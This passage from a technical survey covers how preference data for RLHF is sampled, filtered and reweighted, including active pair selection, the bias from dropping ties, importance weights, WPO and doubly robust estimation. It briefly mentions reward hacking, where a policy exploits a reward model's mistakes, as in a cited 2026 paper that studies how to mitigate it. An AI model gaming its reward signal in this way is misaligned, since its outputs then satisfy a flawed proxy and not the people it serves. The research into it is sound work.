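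Responses that vary in one respect may not vary in another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines whether annotators favored responses that agreed with them, using 9,432 English pairs from Community Alignment. The two responses were equally agreeable in 67.8% of pairs, so those pairs can't help answer the question. In the rest, annotators chose the more agreeable response about half the time.

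Negatively correlated sampling also changes the sampling policy. A model instructed to add variety may write responses it would rarely write in ordinary use, and each response's probability depends on the others in the set. The developer should therefore log the instruction and the full set of responses in order, then calculate their probabilities under that instruction. In the worst-case analysis by Gölz and colleagues, RLHF also had its weakest guarantee when the two responses in a pair were not independent.

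A developer who wants responses the model would write anyway can generate many of them and show people only a varied few. Generating 23 responses costs far less than having people judge them, but this approach can't find a kind of response that the model never produces. *CommunityBench* (2026) selects Reddit comments in a similar way, repeatedly picking one that is relevant to the request but unlike those already picked, and rejecting near-duplicates.

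### Choosing informative pairs

Negatively correlated sampling aims for variety without considering what the reward model has already learned. *Active selection* uses the current reward model to decide which pairs are worth a person's time. Liu and colleagues describe a standard measure of how much a comparison would reveal. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the text. If the two responses differ in their features by a vector $\Delta$, and the first wins with probability $p$, the comparison contributes

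$$I = p(1 - p)\,\Delta \Delta^{\top}$$

to the information about the weights. This is large when the responses differ a lot and the outcome is hard to predict. For the same $\Delta$, a 50–50 comparison contributes about five times as much as a 95–5 one. A *D-optimal design* picks the batch of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of the summed matrices, which keeps the overall uncertainty about the weights small.

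Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that overall uncertainty is the wrong target if the aim is to predict which response wins. Suppose the reward model estimates a lead of 2.0 for one pair, with a standard error of 0.8, and a lead of 0.2 for another, with a standard error of 0.3. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is hardly in doubt. Zhao and Jun therefore consider the ratio

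$$\frac{\text{standard error of the estimated lead}}{|\text{estimated lead}|}$$

which is 0.4 for the first pair and 1.5 for the second. Their design allocates comparisons so that the largest ratio becomes as small as possible, which favors close contests. It needed fewer labels than existing methods in their experiments on real and synthetic preference data.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had more success with the opposite kind of pair. For each prompt, 30 models wrote responses, and a reward model gave each response a score with an uncertainty range. One of the paper's selection rules, DeltaUCB, picks the two responses with the largest possible gap, measured from the top of one range to the bottom of the other. An AI judge then labels the pair. Datasets built this way matched or beat those built with earlier methods, with as little as one-sixth of the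 labels, for training both reward models and policies.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from a rule that also favors large gaps. The rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks response pairs with a large difference in DPO's implied reward. They tested it in online DPO on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Random pairs gave similar or better win rates, and using the rule made each round of labeling and training take about 20 times as long. The rule did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose scores on general benchmarks sometimes collapsed after training on random pairs.

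The different pools may explain the disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues chose among 30 models of very different quality, so a random pair could easily be uninformative. Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single policy, which leaves less to gain from choosing carefully. Neither study used human annotators, who may make more mistakes than an AI judge when two responses are close in quality.

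Active selection creates a bias of its own. Suppose a new model beats an old one in 80% of comparisons on 900 easy prompts and 50% on 100 hard ones, for an overall win rate of 77%. A rule that favors close comparisons sends all the hard prompts to annotators, but only one in ten of the easy ones. The new model then wins 122 of the 190 annotated comparisons, or 64%.

The missing labels are missing at random because the rule for choosing pairs uses only recorded information. But the choice of pairs can still distort the reward model's scores if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe preferences exactly. Beygelzimer (2008) warns in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* that some active learning methods may never reach the best predictor, even with unlimited labels.

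If the developer knows each prompt's chance of selection, weighting prompts by the inverse of that chance corrects the average. In the example, each easy prompt counts ten times, which restores the 77%. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that this correction can be exact because the algorithm created the bias, although the sample still contains more detail about some areas than others. Weighting is less clearly useful for training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) reports that the bias can hurt simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks generalize.

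### Keeping some comparisons random

A rule that always picks the top-ranked pair gives every other pair no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for their absence. The developer can avoid this by reserving a small share of comparisons, say 10%, for random pairs.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a prompt, which form 28 possible pairs. With probability 0.9, the software shows the pair that the active rule ranks first, and with probability 0.1, it shows one of the 28 at random. The top-ranked pair then has a 90.4% chance of being shown, and each of the others has a 0.36% chance. The software should log these probabilities and whether the active rule or the random draw chose the pair, because it may be impossible to reconstruct them after the reward model changes.

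Weighting all the comparisons together would give some of them about 250 times the weight of others, which makes estimates noisy. The developer can use the random comparisons alone for simple averages. In a project with 20,000 comparisons, 2,000 random ones would be enough to estimate a win rate to within about 2 percentage points. The random comparisons can also reveal preferences that the active rule misses because the reward model predicts them incorrectly with high confidence. The developer can set some of the random comparisons aside for evaluation.

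"Random" needs a definition here. A uniform draw from all possible texts would produce gibberish, and the results would depend on arbitrary choices of length limit and vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 200 tokens, about 99.999% of possible sequences are exactly 200 tokens long, so the limit would determine the length of nearly every response. A different vocabulary would change the probability of a given sentence.

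A random slot must therefore have a specified source, such as two independent samples from the current policy or a uniform draw from a listed pool. In the example, the choice among the 28 pairs is uniform, but the eight responses come from the model's distribution. The random comparisons therefore represent what that version of the model writes under those settings, and they become outdated when the policy changes.

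### Dropping comparisons after people have judged them

Developers often remove ties, disagreements and weak preferences before training. These are often the close comparisons that an active selection rule is designed to pick, so a developer who uses such a rule and then filters the data this way may pay for judgments and then delete them.

Consider many pairs in which each annotator has a 70% chance of preferring response A to response B. The true lead of A is about 0.85. Three people judge each pair independently, and the developer can use their votes in different ways:

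| What the reward model trains on | Pairs kept | Recorded wins for A | Learned lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individual votes | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| The majority choice in each pair | 100% | 78.4% | 1.29 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 37% | 92.7% | 2.54 |

If three annotators each independently prefer A to B with probability 0.7, all three choose A with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and B with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. Keeping only unanimous pairs therefore cubes the odds in favor of A and triples A's lead in reward score. The policy that maximizes the penalized RLHF objective would then favor A much too strongly. With $\beta = 1$, training should multiply the odds of writing A instead of B by 2.3, but the exaggerated scores multiply them by 12.7.

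Tripling $\beta$ would fix this if every pair had three annotators. But if some pairs have three and others five, a unanimity rule triples some leads and multiplies others by five, so no single $\beta$ works. The rule also removes most of the comparisons on subjects people disagree about. If a developer had asked for deliberately different responses in order to learn about these disagreements, much of that information would be lost.

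Dropping ties can also exaggerate the reward difference between two responses, depending on how ties arise. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two older statistical models in which a tie is evidence that two rewards are close. In Davidson's model, the remaining votes keep the right odds, so dropping ties loses information but doesn't exaggerate the difference. In the Rao–Kupper model, a person declares a winner only if one response seems better by more than some threshold. With a true difference of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, people declare a tie about 20% of the time, and the remaining votes imply a difference of 1.23. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also finds that ignoring ties biases estimates of preference strength, but it lacked human-labeled data with ties to test this on.

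Removing weak preferences can similarly exaggerate a lead. If people who choose the less popular response usually call it only "slightly better", a rule that drops slight preferences deletes a larger share of that response's wins than of the other's.

Benchmark evidence nonetheless suggests that cleaning can help. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. In the most successful method, six public reward models vote on each pair, and the developer removes the pair if more than half of them disagree with the recorded label. A variant of the method reverses the label instead:

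| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove disputed labels | Reverse disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal by majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the average score on all four datasets. Reversing labels was riskier, and several other methods did worse than no cleaning. The gains may partly reflect biases that reward models share, since deleting human judgments that conflict with six reward models could easily raise the scores from a seventh. GPT-4o's comparisons also favored removal by majority vote, but no people judged the results. The benchmark measures the quality of a policy's responses, which can improve even when the training data exaggerates reward differences, so it doesn't test whether cleaning preserves the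 size of those differences.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, train a small reward model for each criterion, such as truthfulness or instruction following, and keep the examples on which the criteria agree most. In nearly 30% of the examples in UltraFeedback, the criteria conflict. For example, one response may be more truthful while the other follows instructions better. Training on the 30% of the data with the most agreement gave better results than training on all of it.

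Their method treats conflicts mainly as errors in the data. But some conflicts are real trade-offs, and dropping them makes the criteria more strongly correlated in the training data. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, a stronger correlation made reward models less accurate on pairs where the criteria conflict. A developer who filters this way should check the reward model on such pairs.

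It is safer to remove bad data for reasons unrelated to which response won. For Community Alignment, annotators in training sometimes saw test sets in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. The project dropped anyone who failed two or more of these tests. Such a test can exclude inattentive annotators without penalizing unusual opinions.

If a filter depends on the votes, the developer should save the labels it removes and compare how often the filter retains votes for each response. In the example with three annotators, the unanimity rule keeps 49% of votes for A and 9% of votes for B. The filter therefore inflated A's lead by 1.69, the natural logarithm of the ratio between those two rates.

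## Reweighting comparisons toward the current model's responses

A developer who can't afford new judgments can reweight the old ones to better match the current model's responses. If the current model writes detailed answers more often than the model whose responses people judged, the old judgments of detailed answers can count for more. The *importance weight* of a response is its probability under a target policy, here the current model, divided by its probability under the sampling policy, here the older model. Importance weights work well when there are only a few kinds of response, but for long texts they usually leave too little usable data.

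### From missing ratings to policy ratios

Suppose a model gives plain answers 90% of the time and detailed ones 10%. People approve of 60% of the plain answers and 80% of the detailed ones. In a sample of 1,000 answers, they approve of 540 plain and 80 detailed ones, or 62% overall. A new model that gives each kind of answer half the time should get 70% approval.

To estimate that figure from the old judgments, the developer gives each plain answer a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each detailed answer a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The approved plain answers then count as 300 and the approved detailed ones as 400, which makes 700 out of 1,000. In general, for a target policy $\pi$, a sampling policy $\mu$ and any quantity $f$,

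$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[w(y)\,f(y)], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

This holds if the sampling policy can produce every response that the target policy can.

*Inverse propensity weighting*, the recommender method that divides each observed error by the propensity of its rating, follows the same logic. Let $O_{u,i}$ equal 1 if the service has user $u$'s rating of item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Since $O_{u,i}$ equals 1 with probability $P_{u,i}$,

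$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{O_{u,i}\,\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}\right] = \delta_{u,i}$$

so every cell in the table contributes its true error on average.

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on a complete table of film ratings. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with low ratings less likely to appear, and used them to evaluate two sets of predictions. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. A plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which ranked the worse set first. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

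A sample rarely matches the sampling policy's proportions exactly. If 110 of the 1,000 answers happened to be detailed, the calculation above would give 73.7% instead of 70%. *Self-normalized* weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of judgments, which gives 70.5%. It introduces a small bias but often makes estimates vary less. For one set of film predictions, it cut the standard deviation of the estimated error from 0.031 to 0.012.

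### Weighting a pair

A preference pair contains two responses, so its weight is a product of two ratios. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive it by writing out the probability of a record under each policy. Both expressions contain the probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, and these cancel:

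$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\mu(y_w \mid x)\,\mu(y_l \mid x)}$$

The weighted Bradley–Terry loss multiplies each pair's term by this number:

$$L_w(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

The derivation assumes that prompts come from the same source as before, that the two responses are independent samples, and that every pair gets a judgment. If users decide when to vote, these weights don't correct for it.

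In the example with plain and detailed answers, a pair of plain answers gets a weight of 0.31, a mixed pair gets 2.8, and a pair of detailed answers gets 25. Pairs of detailed answers get the largest weight because they make up 1% of the old data but would make up 25% of the pairs the new model produces.

If the Bradley–Terry model describes preferences exactly and the reward model can represent the true scores, there is no bias for weighting to remove, and it only adds noise. Weighting matters when the reward model can't fit every pair. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, the reward model ranked A first when the sampling policy produced each style equally often, and C first when the policy produced A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. If the current policy has moved from the first mix to the second, a developer could get the new ranking from the old comparisons by giving A–B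 and C–A pairs a weight of 0.72 and B–C pairs a weight of 0.09.

### Why long responses use up the sample

Unequal weights make a dataset less informative. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted sample:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is 360 for the 1,000 plain and detailed answers. It is only about 130 for 1,000 pairs, because each pair's weight is the product of two ratios, which makes the weights more uneven. With plenty of data, the effective share of the sample is one divided by the coverage coefficient, and that coefficient is 2.8 for single answers in this example.

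For a longer response, the logarithm of the weight is a sum of one term per token, and such sums are often roughly normal. Suppose the log weights are normal with standard deviation $s$. Weights must average 1 under the sampling policy, which forces the mean log weight to be $-s^2/2$. The average squared weight is then $e^{s^2}$, so the effective share is $e^{-s^2}$:

| Standard deviation of log weights | Effective share | Effective size of 50,000 pairs |
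|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 39,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 18,000 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 920 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 6 |

A standard deviation of 3 doesn't require a large change in the model. If a typical token becomes about 20% more or less likely and the changes are independent, a pair of 100-token responses is enough to reach it. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of such ratios across the sciences, show more generally that if the steps of a sequence are independent and identically distributed, the average squared weight equals the one-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. The effective share therefore shrinks exponentially with length.

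Ackermann and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so the formal condition for weighting holds. But coverage is still too thin to be usable when six pairs out of 50,000 carry nearly all the information. Some sampling settings violate even the formal condition. Top-p sampling, for example, never picks the least likely tokens. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a complete lack of overlap as merely high variance, because adjusting the weights cannot supply judgments of responses that the sampling policy never produces.

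The effective sample size can also be high when coverage is poor. Suppose the current policy devotes 10% of its output to a response that the sampling policy writes once in a million times. A dataset of 50,000 responses probably doesn't include it. Every response in the dataset then has a weight of about 0.9, and the formula gives an effective share of 100%. A developer can detect the problem by sampling fresh responses from the current policy and averaging $\pi/\mu$ over them, which estimates the coverage coefficient without human judgments. In this example, a tenth of the fresh responses would have a ratio of 100,000.

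### Limiting the largest weights

Developers can make weighted estimates steadier by giving up some of the correction. *Clipping* replaces any weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. *Flattening* raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. *Relative weights* put a mixture of the two policies in the denominator:

$$w_\alpha(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\alpha\,\mu(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi(y)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

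Applied to the 1,000 plain and detailed answers, with self-normalization, they give these results:

| Weighting | Weight of a plain answer | Weight of a detailed answer | Detailed share after weighting | Estimated approval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10% | 62% | 1,000 |
| Full | 0.56 | 5 | 50% | 70% | 360 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.56 | 3 | 38% | 67.5% | 543 |
| Flattened, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.75 | 2.24 | 25% | 65% | 800 |
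| Relative, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.58 | 3.57 | 41% | 68.1% | 491 |

Each method gives the right answer for a policy between the old model and the new one. With clipping at 3, for instance, the estimate is correct for a model that gives detailed answers 38% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias unless the developer also loosens the limit. The bias also affects the responses that the new model produces more often than the old one did, which are the responses the correction is meant to address.

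Recommender systems face the same trade-off. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) examines weights for training a recommender. Raising the cap on the weights made training noisier, and a cap of 0.5 worked best. With a cap that low, the correction can reduce the weight of recommendations the new policy rarely makes, but it gives a recommendation that has become 60 times as likely the same weight as one that has become half as likely. A version trained without weights was better at reproducing the old system's most valuable recommendations but had lower estimated value as a new policy, so a test based on the old system's choices would have favored the wrong version.

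Hard clipping has smoother alternatives. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports that its regularized weights produced better policies than two other corrections, especially when the policy that collected the data was poor.

### Retraining a reward model on weighted comparisons

The method that Ackermann and colleagues propose works in stages:

1. The starting model writes two responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the developer trains a reward model with equal weights.
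2. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy against this reward model on 100,000 sampled responses.
3. The developer calculates each original pair's weight under the updated policy and retrains the reward model on the weighted pairs.
4. PPO resumes with the new reward model. The KL penalty now measures distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage, and PPO's optimizer and its network for predicting future reward start afresh.

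Steps 3 and 4 can repeat without new judgments. In theory the reward model should be retrained after every policy update, but that would take too much computing.

The paper proves an error bound for step 3. Assume that no weight exceeds $W$ and that the loss on a single pair never exceeds $C_l$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the retrained reward model's expected loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

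$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W C_l \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The *Rademacher complexity* $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well this kind of reward model can fit random noise, and it shrinks as the number of pairs $n$ grows. Both terms are proportional to the maximum weight $W$, so a $W$ 10 times as large requires about 100 times as many pairs for the same guarantee. If every token can be up to 10% more likely under the current policy, $W$ for two 53-token summaries can reach about 24,000. The bound is on the reward model's loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will be good.

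A toy experiment tested the method under favorable conditions. Each "response" was a point on a plane, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to fit the whole reward surface. Ordinary PPO stalled, while retraining with unflattened weights brought the policy close to the best possible reward in three stages.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. It labeled about 278,000 pairs and later compared each trained model's responses with reference responses. These are the win rates:

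| Task and model | Before training | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
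| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The advantage also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge. In that test, PPO scored 57.0% and the three-stage method 70.4%. Retraining the reward model twice added about 19% to the training time.

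### How much the weights contributed

The weights in the language experiments were nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues used relative weights and also flattened them with an exponent of 0.001. If two pairs' log weights differ by 100 nats (units of natural logarithm), this exponent makes one weight only about 10% larger than the other, whereas the raw ratio would be about $10^{43}$. Even if the raw log weights had a standard deviation of 100, the flattened weights would keep an effective share of 99%. In the example with plain and detailed answers, this exponent would leave the estimate at 62.0%.

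The paper explains the choice as roughly the geometric mean of the token ratios in a 106-token response. A geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.01 for one response, or 0.005 for a pair, so the actual setting is even weaker.

The paper also tested parts of the method separately, with one run of Pythia 1B on summaries for each version:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
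| PPO with the step 4 resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the anchor of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points. The full method added another 1.1 points with two stages and 4.2 with three. Win rates in the main experiment had a standard deviation of two to three points between runs, so the 1.1-point gain could easily be chance.

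The larger difference might be real, but the weights aren't the only possible cause. The full method also trains a new reward model at each stage, and no version did this with equal weights. A newly trained reward model may make different mistakes from the old one, which would stop the policy from exploiting the same mistakes throughout training.

Varying the exponent is another way to test whether the weights matter. If they caused the improvement, much stronger weights should change the results in some consistent way. With two stages and no relative weighting, the win rates were 74.3% at an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03. These results show no trend, even though a 100-nat difference changes a weight by a factor of 20 at 0.03. All four settings beat PPO, which scored 64.4% in the same test, but all four also moved the anchor and retrained the reward model.

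Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the method again on summaries with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The method raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6% in a single run. However, the uncorrected policy had peaked at 55.8% before declining, so stopping early could have achieved nearly as much if the developer could identify that peak. Training the original reward model for five passes over the data instead of one, and retuning the KL penalty, gave the uncorrected method 63.3%. Part of the 37-point gain may therefore reflect an undertrained reward model in the baseline.

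Ono and colleagues' own method weights the policy's updates instead of the old comparisons. The policy learns from whether the reward model scores a response above or below the average for that prompt. If a small change to the reward model would reverse that result, the response gets less weight. This method reached 60.0% alone and 62.3% combined with the retrained reward model. It needs neither the old pairs nor the sampling policy's probabilities.

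These experiments support the complete staged method, and moving the anchor in particular. They don't show that importance weighting improves a language model's reward model, and they barely test whether it could, because the weights were so close to equal. A direct test would keep the new anchor, the resets and the retraining, then compare equal weights with several exponents over several runs. Each three-stage run with Pythia 1B took about 11 hours on eight GPUs.

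### Weighting by the current model's probability alone

An earlier method, weighted preference optimization (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), avoids calculating the sampling policy's probabilities. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $w(x, y_w)\,w(x, y_l)$, where $w(x,y)$ is the current policy's probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and recalculates the weights as the policy changes.

In their derivation, they imagine sampling pairs endlessly from the current policy and keeping only those already labeled in the dataset. Each labeled pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities under that policy. However, the sampling policy has already determined which kinds of response are in the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues show that weighting by $\pi$ instead of $\pi/\mu$ gives a proper correction only if the sampling policy was uniform, meaning it was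 equally likely to write every response.

If the current model gives plain and detailed answers equally often, both kinds get a weight of 0.5 and the estimate stays at 62%, when it should be 70%. If the model hasn't changed, plain answers get a weight of 0.9 and detailed ones 0.1, and the estimate falls to 60.2%, even though the original 62% needed no correction.

Raw probabilities of long texts are also tiny and vary enormously, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. They then adjust for how confident the model is. The default version divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point:

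$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The model's own responses then get similar weights whether the prompt leads to concentrated or spread-out next-token probabilities.

WPO did better than DPO in the paper's experiments. The win rates below are length-adjusted results on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five runs. The mixed data combined the model's own responses with some from GPT-4 Turbo:

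| Model | Training pairs | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Other models' responses | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Other models' responses | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Mixed | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mixed | 44.2% | 45.8% |

Weighting only by the losing response worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting only by the winner usually did worse than DPO. A correction for the sampling policy would treat both responses alike, so these results suggest that WPO helps for another reason, perhaps because the model learns more from mistakes it might make.

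The benefit is not consistent elsewhere. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, WPO beat DPO in three of six settings. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model to prefer human recordings over its own output. Its word error rate rose from 3.9% before training to 4.6% with DPO and 4.8% with WPO. Every preferred response was a human recording, so the dataset contained no pairs in which both responses resembled the model's own output.

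*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the sampling policy in its weights. Its simplest version multiplies the loss on each example response by the full ratio $\pi/\mu$, and the paper reports strong results. It applies the weights to supervised training before reinforcement learning, where each example has one response and there is no preference to learn, so the results don't show how such weights would affect a reward model.

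### When the sampling policy is mixed or unknown

Preference datasets often contain responses from several models. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) represents this by writing the sampling policy as a mixture, where $c_m$ is the share of responses from model $m$:

$$\mu(y \mid x) = \sum_m c_m\,\pi_m(y \mid x)$$

A developer who can run all the models should calculate each response's probability under every model, not just the one that generated it. Suppose two models supply half the responses each, and one short answer has a probability of 10% under the first model, 0.1% under the second and 5% under the current policy. Dividing the current policy's probability by that of the model that generated the answer gives a weight of 0.5 if it was the first model and 50 if it was the second. Dividing instead by the average of the two models' probabilities,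 5.05%, gives a weight of 0.99 in either case. Both methods are right on average, but the second gives much steadier estimates.

For pairs, the developer also has to account for how the software combined the models. If it always picks two different models, the responses are not independent samples from the mixture. The denominator is then

$$\sum_{m,m'} P(m, m' \mid x)\,\pi_m(y \mid x)\,\pi_{m'}(y' \mid x)$$

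where $P(m, m' \mid x)$ is the chance of choosing that combination of models, which the collection log should contain.

Sometimes one of the models belongs to another company and its probabilities aren't available. Leaving it out makes the denominator too small, so the computed weight is an upper limit on the true weight. This limit is useful for responses that the other models also write fairly often, but it may be too large to be useful for responses typical only of the closed model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) cites UltraFeedback as a common dataset with this problem, because some of its responses come from GPT-4.

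A classifier can estimate the ratio without any of these probabilities. The developer collects equal numbers of responses from the dataset and the current policy, for the same prompts, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a response an 80% chance of coming from the current policy, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Chen and colleagues caution that such estimates become extrapolations where the two sources don't overlap. If the classifier can almost always tell the sources apart, the old data has little overlap with the current policy, and the developer shouldn't trust the weights.

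Weighting by category is often more practical than weighting by exact text. The developer could classify old and new responses as plain or detailed, then weight each category by its share of the new responses divided by its share of the old ones. This requires no token probabilities and keeps the effective sample size reasonable if the categories are few and common. It assumes that, within each category, people's judgments of the old responses also apply to the new ones. That assumption fails if, for example, the new model's detailed responses contain more padding.

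Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method that doesn't use weights. It splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then favors responses that have a reasonably high probability under all these policies, since disagreement suggests that the data contains little information about a response. For finite lists of prompts and responses, they prove that the resulting policy can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, even if the developer doesn't know the sampling policy. PEPO also improved on DPO in experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. But it doesn't estimate how people would judge the current model's responses, and its exact sampling procedure becomes slow on prompts where the policies disagree.

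## Combining reweighting with predicted preferences

When responses are long, importance weighting makes little use of most of a preference dataset. Recommender researchers also address selection bias by filling in missing ratings with predictions. Predictions can cover every response, but they may be wrong. A *doubly robust estimator* starts from the predictions and uses the weighted judgments to correct their errors. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the sampling probabilities are right.

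### Correcting predictions with their own errors

In the earlier example, the old model gives plain answers 90% of the time and detailed ones 10%, while the new model gives each half the time. People approve of 60% of plain answers and 80% of detailed ones, so the new model should get 70% approval. Suppose the developer has a preference model that predicts 60% approval for both kinds, which is too low for detailed answers. Averaging its predictions over the new model's answers gives 60% instead of 70%.

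The developer can check these predictions against the 1,000 old answers that people judged. The predictions are right on average for the 900 plain answers and 20 points too low for the 100 detailed ones. Each detailed answer has a weight of 5, so the average weighted error is 0.1 × 5 × 20, or 10 points. Adding this to 60% restores the correct 70%. In general, with $\hat g(y)$ as the predicted approval of response $y$ and $f_i$ as the judgment people gave to response $y_i$, the estimate is

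$$\hat V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat g(y)] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i)}{\hat\mu(y_i)}\,\big(f_i - \hat g(y_i)\big)$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the developer's estimate of the sampling policy.

If the predictions are right, their errors average zero for each kind of answer, so wrong weights do no harm on average. But suppose the predictions are wrong and the developer also believes that the old model gave detailed answers 20% of the time. The weight of a detailed answer falls to 2.5, the correction shrinks to 5 points, and the estimate is 65%. If the developer believed the share was 2%, the weight would be 25 and the estimate an impossible 110%, much worse than the predictions alone. The average error of the estimate is

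$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\big(\hat g(y) - g(y)\big)\left(1 - \frac{\mu(y)}{\hat\mu(y)}\right)\right]$$

where $g(y)$ is the true approval rate. Each term multiplies an error in the predictions by an error in the sampling probabilities, so it vanishes if either is zero.

Predictions can also make an estimate more precise. With 1,000 judgments, weighting alone has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points in this example. Combining it with the poor predictions lowers this to 2.4 points, and perfect predictions lower it to 2.2. Self-normalized weighting also reaches 2.2 points without predictions, so predictions can add little precision when there are only a few kinds of response.

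The developer should measure the predictor's errors on judgments that were not used to train it. A predictor that had memorized its training judgments would make no errors on them, and the correction would disappear. The usual solution is *cross-fitting*, which splits the data into parts and measures errors on each part with a predictor trained on the others.

### Estimating a win rate from pairs

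Preference pairs record which of two responses people preferred, not whether they approved of either. Xu, Ye and colleagues adapt the method to such data in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025). They estimate the chance that people prefer a response from the new policy $\pi$ to one from the sampling policy $\mu$, which they also use as the reference model.

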